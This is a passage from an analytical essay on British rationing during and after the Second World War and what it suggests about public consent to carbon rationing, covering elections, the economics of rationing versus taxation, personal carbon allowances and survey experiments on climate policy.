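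The middle classes changed in a similar way. In 1942 professionals and managers had approved of rationing more than any other occupational group, and workers in heavy industry had approved least. After the war, taxes, prices and shortages cut deeply into middle-class living standards, while full employment compensated manual workers for much of what they went without. Labour's share of the vote among non-manual workers fell from 55 percent in 1945 to 47 percent in 1950, while its working-class support held.

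Two of the groups most favourable to rationing in 1942 later moved furthest from Labour, which kept rationing in peacetime. The comparison is rough, because a vote for Labour is not the same as approval of rationing. But it suggests that approval early in an emergency may not predict who will still be willing to comply ten years later.

### The elections of 1945, 1950 and 1951

Labour's huge victory in July 1945 is unlikely to have been a vote for peacetime rationing, though some writers treat it as one. Japan had not yet surrendered, bread was still unrationed, and both main parties had shared responsibility for rationing in the wartime coalition. Crowcroft and Theakston attribute the result to a desire for a new beginning and to the blame the Conservatives bore for the 1930s. The historian Steven Fielding, in *What did ‘the people’ want?*, questions whether the war had turned great numbers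 of people into enthusiastic Labour voters.

The general elections of February 1950 and October 1951 were the closest voters came to giving a verdict on peacetime rationing. Labour's majority in the House of Commons fell from 146 to 6 in the first, and Labour lost the second.

| | 1950 | 1951 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 13.2 million votes (46.1%) | 13.9 million votes (48.8%) |
| Conservative | 12.5 million (43.5%) | 13.7 million (48.0%) |
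| Liberal | 2.6 million (9.1%) | 0.7 million (2.6%) |
| Majority in Parliament | Labour, 6 seats | Conservative, 17 seats |

Labour won more votes than the Conservatives in both 1950 and 1951, and more in 1951 than in 1945, so the results hardly amount to a popular revolt against rationing. In 1950 new constituency boundaries also hurt the government by moving many of its supporters into seats it would have won anyway. By one estimate, it would have had a majority of about 60 on the old boundaries. That is still less than half its 1945 majority, so the boundary changes explain only part of the fall.

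In 1951 the Liberals could afford only 109 candidates, compared with 475 the year before, and Liberal voters without a candidate preferred the Conservatives to Labour by about six to four. If all 1.9 million votes the Liberals lost had split this way, the Conservatives would have gained nearly 400,000 on Labour. Labour's lead actually shrank by a little under 600,000, so the Liberal collapse could account for about two-thirds of the change.

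The ministers were also ill and exhausted, and the Korean War had forced them into expensive rearmament. The election was so close that almost any factor could be said to have decided it. An internal Labour report of 1952 concluded that the party had lost "in the queue at the butcher's or the grocer's". Crowcroft and Theakston think the Conservatives' use of discontent over living standards was almost certainly central to the defeat, but that the Liberal collapse was perhaps decisive. The two explanations overlap, since the Conservatives courted former Liberals partly by attacking austerity.

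Polls from 1950 also suggest that controls may have lost Labour votes. Petrol rationing ended in May, three months after the election, and polls that month suggested that Labour would have won a majority of 40 or 50 seats. But the economy was also improving, so the end of petrol rationing may not explain all of Labour's gain.

The Conservatives took almost three years to fulfil their promise. Food rationing ended at midnight on 3 July 1954, and the London Housewives Association held a ceremony in Trafalgar Square. The party boasted, in a text included in the Bodleian Libraries' *On this day in 1954* (2011), that the government had replaced scarcity with abundance. The party had offered more food and, importantly, kept rationing until there was enough.

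### Why support faded

Rockoff calls public support for controls a wasting asset and thinks patriotic appeals lost their force once the war was won. He draws on the historians Arthur Schlesinger senior and junior, who believed that Americans will sacrifice for the common good for a time and then tire of it. They expected a conservative period to follow every major war. This fits the American elections reasonably well, but British voters moved sharply to the left in 1945.

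British support for rationing outlived the war, so Roodhouse does not accept patriotism as the whole explanation. He thinks support always depended on fair treatment. As minister, Woolton had similarly believed that a rationing scheme needed justice, impartiality and "general public acceptance of the correctness of its purpose".

The comparison between the two countries supports Roodhouse on this point. Both defeated the same enemies in the same year, but American price and wage controls broke down within about a year, while British rationing lasted for nine. Something other than the enemy must therefore have kept the British system going. The behaviour of the unions probably explains part of the difference. British unions overwhelmingly supported the Labour government almost to the end, although they grew unhappy with its wage freeze. Their members had full employment and a new health service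 to offset the small rations. American unions, by contrast, believed that employers had broken the bargain first.

But Rockoff is right that the support wore away. The poll leads, the local elections and the loss of middle-class votes all suggest this, and they began about two years after victory. Both historians can be right, because a housewife could think coupons the fairest way to share out too little meat and still vote for the party that promised her more of it. Woolton's second condition was probably the one that failed, since many people no longer saw why there was so little to share, though few had come to prefer unequal shares.

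### What this means for a longer effort

Britain rationed goods for six years in war and nine in peace, the longest test in any democracy of whether public consent to collective sacrifice lasts. Support held through the first half of that period and weakened in the second. Even the fast climate programmes proposed by Delina and by Randers and Gilding would need support to hold for 15 to 20 years.

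The British test was also easier in that ministers always presented rationing as temporary, and from 1948 they were able to lift one control after another. A carbon ration would have to shrink every year to work. People might not feel this as a loss if they could heat their homes and drive without burning fuel, because they would need less and less of what was rationed. If clean alternatives came too slowly, people would face a decade of tightening rations after they had stopped feeling in danger, which British governments never attempted to impose.

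A fifteen-year programme would also have to survive at least three British general elections. In 1951 the Conservatives accepted most of what the Labour government had achieved but promised to end rationing, which people encountered every week at the butcher's. They did not need to persuade voters that fair shares were wrong or that the welfare state was a mistake. An opposition party could similarly support the climate target and campaign only against the carbon ration.

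## The economics of rationing and taxation, applied to carbon

A government that wants people to burn less fuel can ration it, or tax it and let each household decide how much to give up. British ministers had the same choice at the start of the war, when Keynes and others suggested keeping private cars off the road by raising petrol duty and the price of vehicle and driving licences.

### Why ministers rationed petrol instead of taxing it

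In his *Memorandum submitted to the Environmental Audit Select Committee*, Roodhouse (2007) explained why the government refused. Drivers renewed their licences once a year, so a higher fee would have changed their behaviour too slowly. It would also have cost a doctor on his rounds as much as a man driving to the races. A higher petrol duty would have worked sooner, but firms would have passed it on to their customers, adding to inflation. Among private motorists, it would have fallen hardest on the upper-working-class and lower-middle-class people who ran motorbikes and second-hand cars.

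Officials also needed to know how much petrol civilians would use. If the Treasury had relied on a fuel duty, it would have had to guess how far drivers would cut back, and a bad guess could have left the forces short. With rationing, officials started from the amount they could spare and issued coupons to match.

The case for rationing food was stronger still. Higher taxes could reduce people's spending, and welfare payments could help the poor cope with higher prices. But as Roodhouse points out, neither could ensure that everyone got enough basic food at a price they could afford.

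Keynes accepted rationing for a few necessities. In *How to Pay for the War* (Keynes, 1940), he proposed withholding part of people's pay in blocked savings accounts, which the government would release in the first post-war slump. He preferred this to rationing everything, because tastes differ and it would be "ludicrous" to make everyone divide their spending the same way. He would let the price of a scarce luxury rise, but he saw a sound case for rationing a necessity that was scarce for a special reason, such as bacon after the war interrupted trade with Denmark.

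Keynes also calculated that taking every pound of income above £500 a year would raise only about two-thirds of the extra money the government needed, so any tax large enough to pay for the war had to reach working-class households. A carbon tax meant to cut emissions deeply would have to reach them too. Wood, Lawlor and Freear (2023), in *Rationing and Climate Change Mitigation*, cite an Oxfam estimate that the richest tenth of people in Britain cause 27 percent of the emissions from consumption, so almost three-quarters would remain even if that tenth stopped emitting.

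### Two households and seventy litres

An invented example shows how the policies differ. When petrol costs £1 a litre, a richer household uses 60 litres a month and a poorer one uses 40. Then the monthly supply falls from 100 litres to 70. The price would have to rise to £2 a litre to cut demand to 70 litres, and the richer household would then buy 50 litres and the poorer one 20.

| Policy | Richer household | Poorer household | Money |
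|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shortage | 60 litres | 40 litres | |
| Tax of £1 a litre | 50 litres | 20 litres | The government collects £50 and £20 |
| Equal rations, no trading | 35 litres | 35 litres | No payments |
| Equal rations, trading allowed | 50 litres | 20 litres | The richer household pays the poorer one £15 |
| Tax of £1 a litre, returned equally | 50 litres | 20 litres | Each receives £35, so the richer loses £15 overall and the poorer gains £15 |

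If trading is legal and petrol still costs £1, a coupon for one litre will sell for about £1, because the richer household is willing to pay £2 in total for an extra litre. The poorer household sells 15 of its 35 coupons.

A tax returned in equal shares comes very close to the same result as tradable rations. The main difference is that with rations the government fixes the total and lets the coupon price vary, whereas with a tax it fixes the price and lets the total vary. Households also receive their rations in advance but might have to wait for their share of the tax.

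The objection that a fuel tax hurts the poor most is therefore much weaker if the government refunds the money. Roodhouse cites a study by Paul Ekins and Simon Dresner, which found that flat-rate green taxes would hit the poorest hardest, and that varying the rates could prevent this but would cost more to run. An equal refund is another remedy, but it does not change who cuts back. The poorer household halves its driving while the richer one gives up a sixth. Only the ban on trading reverses this, with the richer household giving up 25 litres and the poorer one 5.

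### Kalecki's buy-back and the Weeks plan

When clothes rationing began in 1941, the Board of Trade warned the public in a leaflet, reproduced by The National Archives, that selling coupons "would defeat the purpose" of fair shares. Officials feared that wealthier people would buy coupons to avoid any real change in how they lived. They also doubted that sellers would gain much, because the sellers' extra spending would push up prices. Price control would have limited these increases for rationed goods, but not for other goods and services.

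In 1941 the economist Michal Kalecki suggested a compromise in which the government would buy back unused coupons at a fixed price, equal to the value of the goods they covered. In the example above, the poorer household could still sell its 15 spare coupons, but the richer one would have to manage on 35 litres, leaving the government 15 litres for other uses. Kalecki's plan would have largely met the objection about equal sacrifice, but it would have cost the Treasury money and given people more to spend at a time of inflation. Officials rejected it along with free trading.

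Reddaway thought future governments should consider points rationing first, except for essentials whose supply they could not guarantee. Roodhouse adds that petrol and coal could have shared a points scheme if their supply had been guaranteed. That would have been close to a modern carbon allowance, which a person could use for petrol, gas or electricity.

The Treasury came closest to accepting tradable rations in 1947, when Britain was desperately short of dollars. Hugh Weeks, an official on its economic planning staff, proposed replacing the petrol ration with points for a group of goods that cost dollars to import, including petrol, tobacco, sweets and films. Post offices would buy and sell the points at a rate set by the government. Richard Clarke, a senior Treasury official, liked that this would move money from heavy consumers to frugal ones. "If you are vicious you pay through the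 nose for the privilege," he wrote, while the poor but virtuous would collect the money. His one reservation was that trading might cause inflation.

The departments that ran rationing defeated the plan. Their officials said it would need a new bureaucracy and could not start quickly. They expected it to confuse the public, encourage forgery and lead people to trade other coupons illegally. These were mostly practical objections, and computers have since removed some of them.

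Ministers were no more willing to loosen the system. In May 1947, Viscount Hinchingbrooke asked Prime Minister Clement Attlee to extend points rationing, arguing that the way to overcome the black market was to legalise what was then illegal (Hansard, 1947). Attlee called a points system for everything "quite an impossible proposition".

### When rationing meets needs better than price

Economists often defend prices because they direct a scarce good to the people who want it most, but prices also direct it to the people with the most money. Weitzman (1977), in *Is the price system or rationing more effective ...?*, worked out when each effect is larger.

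Weitzman measured a person's need by how much he or she would buy compared with other people on the same income. In the ideal distribution, each person gets what he or she would buy if everyone had the same income. Equal rations miss this ideal because needs differ, and a market misses it because incomes differ. Weitzman scored each system by the average of the squared errors and subtracted the market's score from that of rationing:

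Advantage of the price system = V(need) − B²p²V(λ)

V is variance, a measure of how widely something is spread. B is how strongly people respond to price, p is the price at which demand equals supply, and λ is the value of an extra pound to each person, which is higher for the poor. The price system does better than rationing when the result is positive and worse when it is negative.

If the two households in the example need petrol equally, the ideal is 35 litres each, which is what equal rations provide, and the market allocation is off by 15 litres per household. But if they have the same income and one buys 50 litres only because its members live far from work, the market allocation is ideal and equal rations are off by 15 litres per household. Real households differ in both need and income. Weitzman's result is also consistent with Keynes's view that rationing bread and sugar, which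 people use in roughly similar amounts, did little harm, while rationing clothes and books did much more.

The formula implies that rationing becomes more attractive as emissions cuts get deeper. The price is squared in the second term, so if it doubles and nothing else changes, the market's error from unequal incomes quadruples. A small carbon tax would therefore distort the distribution of fuel much less than one high enough to halve driving within a few years. The formula doesn't show whether rationing or taxation is better for carbon in general, because both incomes and energy needs vary widely.

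Weitzman left out what happens to the money people pay, which he warned "might just be the most relevant consideration of all". A government that returned the revenue from a carbon tax equally could leave poorer people better off even if they ended up with less fuel. He thought that legal resale of ration tickets would likewise make everyone better off by the usual standards of economics, but would not necessarily get more of the good to the people who most need it.

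### Carbon allowances and the 2008 study

The British environmentalist Mayer Hillman proposed personal carbon rations in 1991. Under a personal carbon allowance, each person would receive an equal yearly budget of emissions. The UK Energy Research Centre (UKERC) describes a version that would cover household energy, private transport and flights, but not public transport or the carbon emitted in making the things people buy. People could sell any unused allowance.

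The economist David Fleming designed an economy-wide scheme called tradable energy quotas. As Wood and colleagues describe it, Britain's Committee on Climate Change would set a carbon budget for each year. A registrar would give 40 percent of it to adults for free and sell the rest to businesses and other organisations. Households would start with a year's supply of units and receive more each week. Anyone buying fuel or electricity would hand over units as well as money. The retailer would pass the units to the wholesaler, and so on up the supply chain to the fuel's producer or importer, which would return them to the registrar. Wartime coupons went back to manufacturers in much the same way. The registrar would issue fewer units every year.

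The idea gained political support in 2006, when the environment secretary, David Miliband, promoted it. His department, Defra, commissioned a study of whether such a scheme was practical. The study found no insurmountable technical obstacle, but estimated that the scheme would cost between £700 million and £2 billion to set up and up to £2 billion a year to run, as the environmental news site edie reported in *Defra personal carbon trading ahead of its time*. The running cost could have been roughly £40 a year per adult. Many members of the public in the study thought the scheme would be inconvenient and complicated, and questioned whether it would achieve much.

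In *Personal carbon trading evaluation published* (2008), Defra called personal carbon trading "ahead of its time" and announced that it would not continue its research. It did not rule out a scheme if the costs and benefits changed. MPs on the Environmental Audit Committee disagreed with the decision. In their *Fifth Report*, they accepted that cost and public resistance were serious challenges but called for more work to start urgently. According to Fawcett (2010), Defra expected universities and research organisations to continue the work.

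Academic interest revived in 2020, when Samuel Alexander and Joshua Floyd returned to Fleming's quotas. In 2021 Tina Fawcett and three colleagues published *Personal carbon allowances revisited*. Falling computing costs have probably weakened Defra's financial objection since 2008, but the objections about inconvenience and public support do not depend on technology in the same way.

### Should people be able to sell their allowance?

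Nearly all these proposals allow trading. Fawcett told the writer Stan Cox that she had never seen a thoughtful proposal for carbon rationing without it. Wood and colleagues reply that Britain had a working example of rationing without trading in the 1940s. They would rather not call tradable schemes "rationing", because such schemes let wealthy people consume more while the poor do most of the cutting back.

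Wood and colleagues argue that advocates of trading misunderstand why a poor household has allowances to sell. The household has the same needs and desires as a rich one but has run out of money to buy the goods. They point out that 13 percent of households in England were already living in fuel poverty. They want controlled prices alongside non-tradable rations, so that poor people can afford to use their full share. Some of the lowest emitters might then use more energy, even as the national total fell.

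They also reject the argument that trading simply adds a choice. Price control lets people buy fuel for less than the market price, an option they would otherwise lack. Societies already forbid some other sales. A rich person cannot pay someone else to do his jury service, and parents cannot sell a child's place at a state school.

A government could control prices and also allow trading, which weakens the argument about choice. In the example, the poorer household could still keep all 35 coupons and buy 35 litres at £1, just as it could if trading were illegal. It sells because it prefers the money. That preference may reflect hardship, but banning the sale would not relieve it. The case for the ban therefore depends mainly on limiting what the rich can consume, and on whether the public would refuse to cooperate if the rich could buy more.

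Wood and colleagues rely on the wartime record for this second point. They quote a May 1941 Ministry of Information report, which found that people would put up with great hardship if they believed all classes were enduring it equally. The anger over luxury restaurant meals in 1942 also supports their argument. They also cite Labour's 1945 victory, which is much weaker evidence.

The wartime reports are good evidence that people wanted equal burdens, but they contain little about trading itself. Mothers who sold their spare clothing coupons saw nothing wrong in it, but the government never tried the Weeks plan, so we don't know whether the public would have accepted a post office openly selling extra petrol to anyone who could pay.

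A version of Kalecki's buy-back might suit carbon better than either side's proposal. The government could buy unused allowances and cancel them, which would pay low emitters without letting high emitters buy more, and emissions would fall below the limit. But taxpayers would have to provide the money that wealthy buyers would otherwise pay.

### Equal shares and unequal needs

One clear practical advantage of trading is that a family with a draughty house can buy extra allowances without asking permission. If trading is illegal, officials have to decide whose needs justify a larger ration.

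Wartime planners expected to vary rations according to need. William Beveridge's 1942 fuel-rationing plan would have given extra fuel to people over 65 and to the long-term sick or disabled. It also divided Britain into three climate zones, with the largest rations in Scotland and northern England. Conservative MPs and mine owners blocked the plan, so the public never had a chance to judge it. Most modern carbon-rationing schemes give every adult the same amount.

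The Board of Trade did have to judge needs when it rationed clothes. According to *Civil Industry and Trade*, a volume of the British official history, the Board hurriedly gave underground miners 60 extra coupons in the first year, almost doubling their ration. Other trades then demanded extra coupons too, but nobody in government knew how quickly a shipbuilder or a chemical worker wore out his trousers. One official wrote that every attempt to make the allowances more exact only made the scheme more complicated.

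In the second year the board gave every manual worker ten extra coupons. It also gave factories in a few heavy industries a pool of coupons for works committees to share out. Officials had expected the pools to use 15 million coupons, but they used only 8 million, and the committees seemed scrupulous about returning the surplus. A miner's total fell from 126 coupons to 68 without causing a strike. Workers evidently accepted a much smaller ration when they thought the method was fair. A modern government could let local bodies award extra carbon allowances in a similar way, though a council would know much less about its residents' heating than a works committee knew about its members.

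Clothes rationing was also harder on the poor, because cheap clothes gave less wear for each coupon. In September 1943 the board lowered the number of coupons needed for some low-grade garments. A government could not make the same adjustment for carbon, because a cubic metre of gas causes the same emissions in an old boiler as in a new one. It would have to give families with inefficient homes a larger allowance or help them to insulate.

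### Scarcity made by law

Butter was short during the war because Britain could not import enough of it, so a larger ration would only have lengthened the queues. A government that rationed carbon could raise the ration at any time, because the petrol would still be available. Wood and colleagues concede that ministers would be tempted to do this, and that the temptation would probably make carbon rationing less popular than wartime rationing. They argue that the scarcity is still real, because forests, oceans and the atmosphere can take in only so much carbon dioxide without dangerous warming. Shoppers, however, cannot see that limit. In The New Republic's *The Climate Case for Rationing*, Wood admitted that matching the wartime level of support would be "a hard sell".

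Government decisions also caused some wartime shortages, such as the shortage of clothes after officials moved workers and factories into war production. Across much of the United States, officials rationed petrol to save tyres, even though petrol itself was not scarce. This is the closest wartime parallel to a carbon ration, because it limited one good to protect another. But American drivers could see their own tyres wearing out and knew they would struggle to replace them, while drivers under a carbon ration cannot see a similar connection between their own driving and what the ration protects.

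Wood and colleagues suggest that governments could make the shortage visible by first closing coal mines, stopping new oil exploration and restricting fuel imports or sales, and then rationing what was left. The public would then see rationing as a way of sharing a shortage, as it did in the war.

That approach would make price control essential. If a government limited supply to 70 litres in the example and did nothing else, petrol would rise to £2 and sellers would collect an extra £70. With carbon allowances, the government limits what people may buy instead. Petrol can stay at £1, and the £70 goes to the public as the value of their allowances. A scheme like Fleming's therefore shares out the gains from scarcity without price control, but people have to accept a limit even though filling stations have plenty of petrol.

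A carbon tax is no safer from political pressure than rationing. In 2018 the French government abandoned a planned increase in fuel tax after mass protests. Under Fleming's scheme, the Committee on Climate Change would set the yearly budget, which would make it harder for a minister to relax the limit just before an election, though Parliament could still change the law.

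## Surveys and experiments on rationing for the climate

Researchers asked nearly 9,000 people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United States about limiting fossil fuels, and 38 percent favoured rationing while 39 percent favoured a tax. Uppsala University's *Support for meat rationing to protect climate* reports that the researchers had expected less support for rationing because it restricts consumption directly. The result suggests that rationing need not be less popular than a fuel tax, though neither had majority support.

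The results for food were different. In *Time to Reconsider Rationing?* (Lindgren 2024), 33 percent of respondents supported rationing meat and other high-emission foods, while 44 percent supported taxing them. Lindgren, who led the study, thinks rationing may appeal to people because an equal allowance does not depend on income. That may explain support for rationing fuel, but it can't explain why more people supported taxing these foods than rationing them.

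People in India and South Africa were more favourable to both kinds of rationing than people in the other countries. Many Germans and Americans strongly opposed rationing meat. However, more Germans strongly opposed a fuel tax than fuel rationing. Across the whole sample, people who worried about climate change were the most likely to support rationing, and younger and better-educated people were also more favourable.

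A limit that doesn't apply at home can also be more popular than a tax. Pechey, Reynolds and colleagues (2022), in *Acceptability of policies to reduce consumption of red and processed meat*, asked 2,215 British adults about a rule that no more than a quarter of meals in hospitals and other public bodies could contain red or processed meat. Forty percent supported it and 31 percent opposed it. Only 27 percent supported a tax that would raise the price of such meat by a fifth, and 57 percent opposed it. But the rule wouldn't limit how much meat people could eat at home, so this is weak evidence that they would accept a personal meat ration.

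### Which features people object to

When people are asked about "rationing" without further detail, each has to imagine the scheme. In *The impact of policy design on public opposition to restrictive climate policies*, Lindvall, Lindgren and Jagers (2026) tried to find out which details mattered. They surveyed more than 3,000 Swedes in two conjoint experiments, one on transport fuel and one on red meat.

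In a conjoint experiment, people judge several versions of a policy with different features. One version might give everybody the same amount of petrol at a fixed price, and another might give more to people with long journeys but let the price rise. Because the features are combined at random, researchers can estimate how much each one raises or lowers opposition.

Twenty-three percent of the Swedes strongly opposed every version, but most of the others changed their answers depending on the design. Opposition fell when the ration was larger, when it took people's needs into account, when people could keep consuming similar amounts over time, and when price rises were limited.

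The preferences for price control and for extra rations based on need fit the wartime record, and they support part of Wood and colleagues' case for controlled prices. The other two preferences are hard to reconcile with climate policy, because a larger ration saves less carbon and a carbon ration has to shrink every year. The experiment also doesn't show that 77 percent of Swedes would accept a well-designed rationing scheme. Some of that 77 percent may have opposed almost every version, and no single design could include every feature that somebody wanted.

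Lindvall is also leading a project on whether people would accept tradable rations. According to the Institute for Futures Studies' *Rationing for the climate*, the project includes an experiment in Sweden and Britain on rationing flights and meat. It will vary whether people may trade their rations and whether the government adds subsidies. The wartime evidence doesn't settle whether the public would refuse to cooperate if the rich could buy more, and the experiment's results could help answer that question.

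### Advice and orders

*An empirically based dynamic approach to sustainable climate policy design* (Schmelz and Bowles, 2026) reports an April 2022 survey of a representative sample of 3,306 Germans. The survey covered five lifestyle changes, including eating less meat, keeping cars out of city centres and giving up short flights. Respondents said how far they agreed with making each change if the government strongly recommended it, and then if the government required it and checked compliance. The answers below are about heating the living room to no more than 21°C.

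| | If voluntary | If enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Fully agreed | 43% | 15% |
| Agreed, fully or less strongly | 63% | 25% |
| Did not agree at all | 11% | 43% |

Opposition to an enforced limit was greatest for meat, at about three-fifths of the sample. Schmelz and Bowles call this reaction control aversion. Its best predictor was the feeling that a rule "restricts my freedom". The share of people who felt this ranged from 25 percent for the limit on short flights to 48 percent for the limit on meat. Schmelz and Bowles suggest that Germans minded losing short flights less because they had decent trains. People who believed a measure would work were usually less averse to enforcement, but this belief made no difference for meat or heating.

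In March 1942 the British public wanted orders instead of appeals, according to the Ministry of Information's reports. This conflicts less than it seems to with the German survey, which measured how comfortable people were with making the change themselves, not whether they supported the law or would obey it. Someone who resents being told to turn down their heating might still vote for a rule that makes everyone do it. The survey is therefore better evidence of how much resentment a ration might cause than of how many people would reject one.

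### Declaring war on climate change

Many of the mobilisation writers hoped that the language of war would make people more willing to make sacrifices. The psychologists Stephen Flusberg, Teenie Matlock and Paul Thibodeau tested such language in 2017. According to The Conversation's *Communicating climate change*, they asked 3,000 Americans to read a short invented news article about cutting emissions. One version described a "war against" climate change, another described a "race against" it, and a third called it an "issue".

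People who read an article describing action on climate change as a war saw more urgency and more risk than those who read one describing it as a race, and said they were more willing to conserve energy. Whether the article set a near or a distant deadline made no difference. Readers of a version with neither metaphor tended to fall between the other two groups, so the gap between "war" and "race" overstates what a campaigner would gain by adding war language to an ordinary article.

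Gaele, Okonski and Martinez-Cruz (2025), in *The climate battle in America*, compared the war article with the plain one more directly. They measured the attitudes of 126 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, before and after reading. On a scale from 7 to 42, average support for climate action rose from 28.9 to 29.6 among those who read the war article and fell from 29.4 to 29.2 among those who read the plain one. The increase was statistically significant only among Democrats, while Republicans became more afraid but hardly more supportive.

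Even this small effect may not be due to the metaphor, because the war article was more alarming in several ways. Gaele and colleagues had added exclamation marks and an "enemy" to it, and had removed the deadline and the word "excessive" from the plain article.

*Utjecaj metafore rata i vremenskog roka na percepciju klimatskih promjena* (Hinić, 2023), a Croatian master's thesis, used much the same design as the 2017 experiment. Hinić gave 310 volunteers an article that described climate change as either a war or a problem, with a deadline of 10 or 100 years. Neither the metaphor nor the deadline had a significant effect on their concern, their sense of urgency or their willingness to change their behaviour. The sample was not representative, and it was too small to rule out an effect as slight as the American one.

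Flusberg and his colleagues later concluded in *War metaphors in public discourse* (2018) that the effects of war metaphors depend on context, and that blanket claims about whether they work are misguided.

Other stirring appeals have also done badly in repeat experiments. In a 2018 study, a threatening message about climate change made young adults see more risk and want to take part in activism. *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults* describes a repeat with the same materials and a similar sample, which did not reproduce either effect. FORRT's *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, an entry in a database of repeated experiments, records another failure in 2026, in which appeals to conservative values did not narrow the gap between American liberals and conservatives.

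### Calling it an emergency

The word "emergency" has had even less effect than "war". Feldman and Hart, two American researchers, showed people news stories written as tweets that used "climate change", "climate crisis" or "climate emergency". Axios' *What moves the climate communications needle* (2021) reports that the choice of words mattered less than whether a story was about damage or solutions. According to the study's abstract, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Word of the Week*, the terms had no effect on fear, hope, support for policies or plans to take political action. "Climate emergency" did make the news seem slightly less credible.

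Goldwert, Doell and colleagues tested ten climate terms on 6,132 people, first in 63 countries and then again in the United States. They found that the choice of term did not affect people's willingness to act (*Climate change terminology does not influence willingness to take climate action*, 2024).

In a third experiment, 5,137 Americans each answered questions about one of five terms. Grist reports that about 70 percent were concerned about "climate change" or "global warming", 65 percent about a "climate crisis" or "climate emergency", and 48 percent about "climate justice". Wändi Bruine de Bruin, who led the study, thinks the newer phrases caused less concern because people did not know them. *Should we change the term we use for “climate change”?* found that people who were unfamiliar with a term were generally less willing to support climate policies or eat less red meat. Differences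 in willingness between the terms were "small at best", according to the study as quoted by the British Psychological Society.

These experiments are good evidence against relying on a change of vocabulary, but they are a poor test of what happened in the war. British civilians learned that they were in an emergency from blackouts, air raids and having relatives in the forces, not from a single word in a newspaper. A government that declared a climate emergency and then acted on it, by banning new petrol cars for example, might change people's minds in a way that a headline can't. Also, no participants in these studies were asked to accept a ration.

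### Whether others would do their share

Lindgren says many people seem willing to consume less for the climate "as long as others do the same". If so, their consent to rationing could depend on whether they believe their neighbours will also consume less.

In 2021 and 2022, interviewers for the Gallup World Poll asked almost 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1 percent of their household income every month to fight global warming. Sixty-nine percent said yes, but on average people guessed that only 43 percent of their fellow citizens would. For each percentage point higher that people guessed, their own chance of saying yes was 0.46 percentage points higher. This would fit conditional consent, in which people agree to give if they expect others to, but generous people may also assume that others are like them.

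Researchers have tried to test this by telling people the true figures. Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, surveyed 3,653 people in 11 countries. People underestimated the share of their compatriots who held pro-climate views, by amounts ranging from 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia to 20.8 in Brazil. Telling them the real number had almost no effect, though it may have made them slightly more willing to speak up.

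Kevin Tiede and his colleagues at the University of Erfurt compared what people said with what they did. Their five experiments involved more than 5,000 people in Germany and the United States. In one, they asked participants whether they would donate 1 percent of their household income to the conservation charity WWF, then gave them the chance to do so. Milligan (2026) reports the results in *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action*.

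| | Actual share | Average guess about others |
|---|---|---|
| Said they would give | 37% | 34% |
| Gave | 4% | 23% |

People slightly underestimated how many would promise money and greatly overestimated how many would pay it. Tiede's team thinks both errors occur because people's guesses drift towards the middle, which makes them too low for large shares and too high for small ones. In later experiments, telling people that 68 percent were willing to give made them more willing to promise money but no more likely to pay.

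Tiede's participants underestimated support for popular climate policies but overestimated it for unpopular restrictions, which makes the Gallup figures somewhat less encouraging for rationing. If only 38 percent of people favour fuel rationing, the public may already overestimate support for it, and a campaign to publicise the true figure could reduce that support.

A donation is not a very good stand-in for a ration, however, because a woman who gives to WWF can't make her neighbour give, whereas a ration binds them both. Schmelz and Bowles came closer to testing this advantage of rationing. They described enforcement to some of their German respondents in terms meant to appeal to people who would do their share if others did, and expected these people to welcome penalties for anyone who didn't. The wording had almost no effect. People who described themselves as altruistic even reacted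 more strongly than others against compulsion.

The evidence is mixed for the other half of conditional consent, trust in the government. Pechey and colleagues found that British people who trusted the government were somewhat more favourable to measures against meat. But *Political trust and climate policy choice*, a German conjoint experiment, found that trust made no difference to which climate policies people chose, although its authors had expected it to. The wartime evidence for both halves is stronger, perhaps because people could see whether shops and neighbours were keeping to the rules.

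### Answers given with full shelves

All of these respondents were judging policies that did not exist, and they gave up nothing by saying yes. The gap between 37 and 4 percent suggests that such answers may be a poor guide to what people would do. Tiede cautions that more people might have given money if they had had longer to decide and could have chosen the charity. Still, a government would be unwise to assume that the 38 percent who supported fuel rationing would all defend it once they had used up their petrol ration.

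The lack of a shortage could bias the answers in the opposite direction, against rationing. People today compare rationing with buying as much as they can afford, so they have less reason to like it than British housewives in 1942, who compared it with queues and empty shops. Polls taken during real fuel shortages are a better guide to what people accept when the alternative is going without.

Opinions may also change once a measure begins, as they did when British housewives got used to the orange scheme. Researchers today have studied this less. Oeko-Institut's *Increasing public support for climate policy*, a German review, lists the timing and order of policies, and trial runs, among the influences on support that need more study.

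The German survey gives some reason to doubt that people would get used to a carbon ration. Schmelz and Bowles had questioned the same panel about Covid rules since early in the pandemic, and its members remained averse to compulsion after two years of those rules. They reacted 52 percent more strongly against enforced climate measures than against enforced Covid measures. But Schmelz and Bowles asked about heating just before the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, so the answers can't show how people felt once gas was scarce and Germany limited room temperatures.

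Schmelz and Bowles do not conclude that governments should give up on compulsion. They use a simple model to show how a temporary ban on petrol cars in cities could succeed even if people resented it. In the model, a person buys an electric car when

cost of an electric car − v < cost of a petrol car

where v is the extra amount that he or she would pay for the sake of the climate. Electric cars become cheaper to own as more people buy them, because factories produce on a larger scale and charging stations spread. A ban makes petrol cars less useful and so more costly to own, but it may also lower v by annoying people. If the first effect is large enough, sales of electric cars pass a tipping point and keep growing after the government lifts the ban. If the annoyance is too great, drivers go back to petrol as soon as they can.

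A petrol ration could work in the same way, and would then need public consent only until most drivers had switched. This would make the duration claim much easier to satisfy than it was for British food rationing, which did not reduce people's appetite for meat and sugar.

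## Later emergencies, from the 1973 oil shock to the fuel crisis of 2026

In response to a drought, Cape Town cut its water use from about 1.2 billion litres a day in early 2015 to just over 500 million three years later. Governments have asked for restraint in several other emergencies since the Second World War. The results are firmer evidence than survey answers, because people had to give something up. But most of these emergencies were short, and prices or penalties often rose during the appeals.

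### The oil shock of 1973

In October 1973 Arab oil producers began to cut their output. They also stopped selling oil to the United States and the Netherlands, which they accused of supporting Israel in that month's war. By January the price of oil had roughly quadrupled.

The British government issued petrol coupons through post offices from the end of November 1973 but never used them. It relied instead on a 50 mph speed limit and on appeals to drive less and heat fewer rooms. One minister recommended brushing teeth in the dark. Officials showed they could prepare a petrol ration within weeks, but nobody found out whether drivers would have accepted it. The three-day week of early 1974, which restricted most firms' use of electricity, resulted mainly from a dispute with coal miners. The energy it saved is therefore poor evidence of how people respond to appeals about oil.

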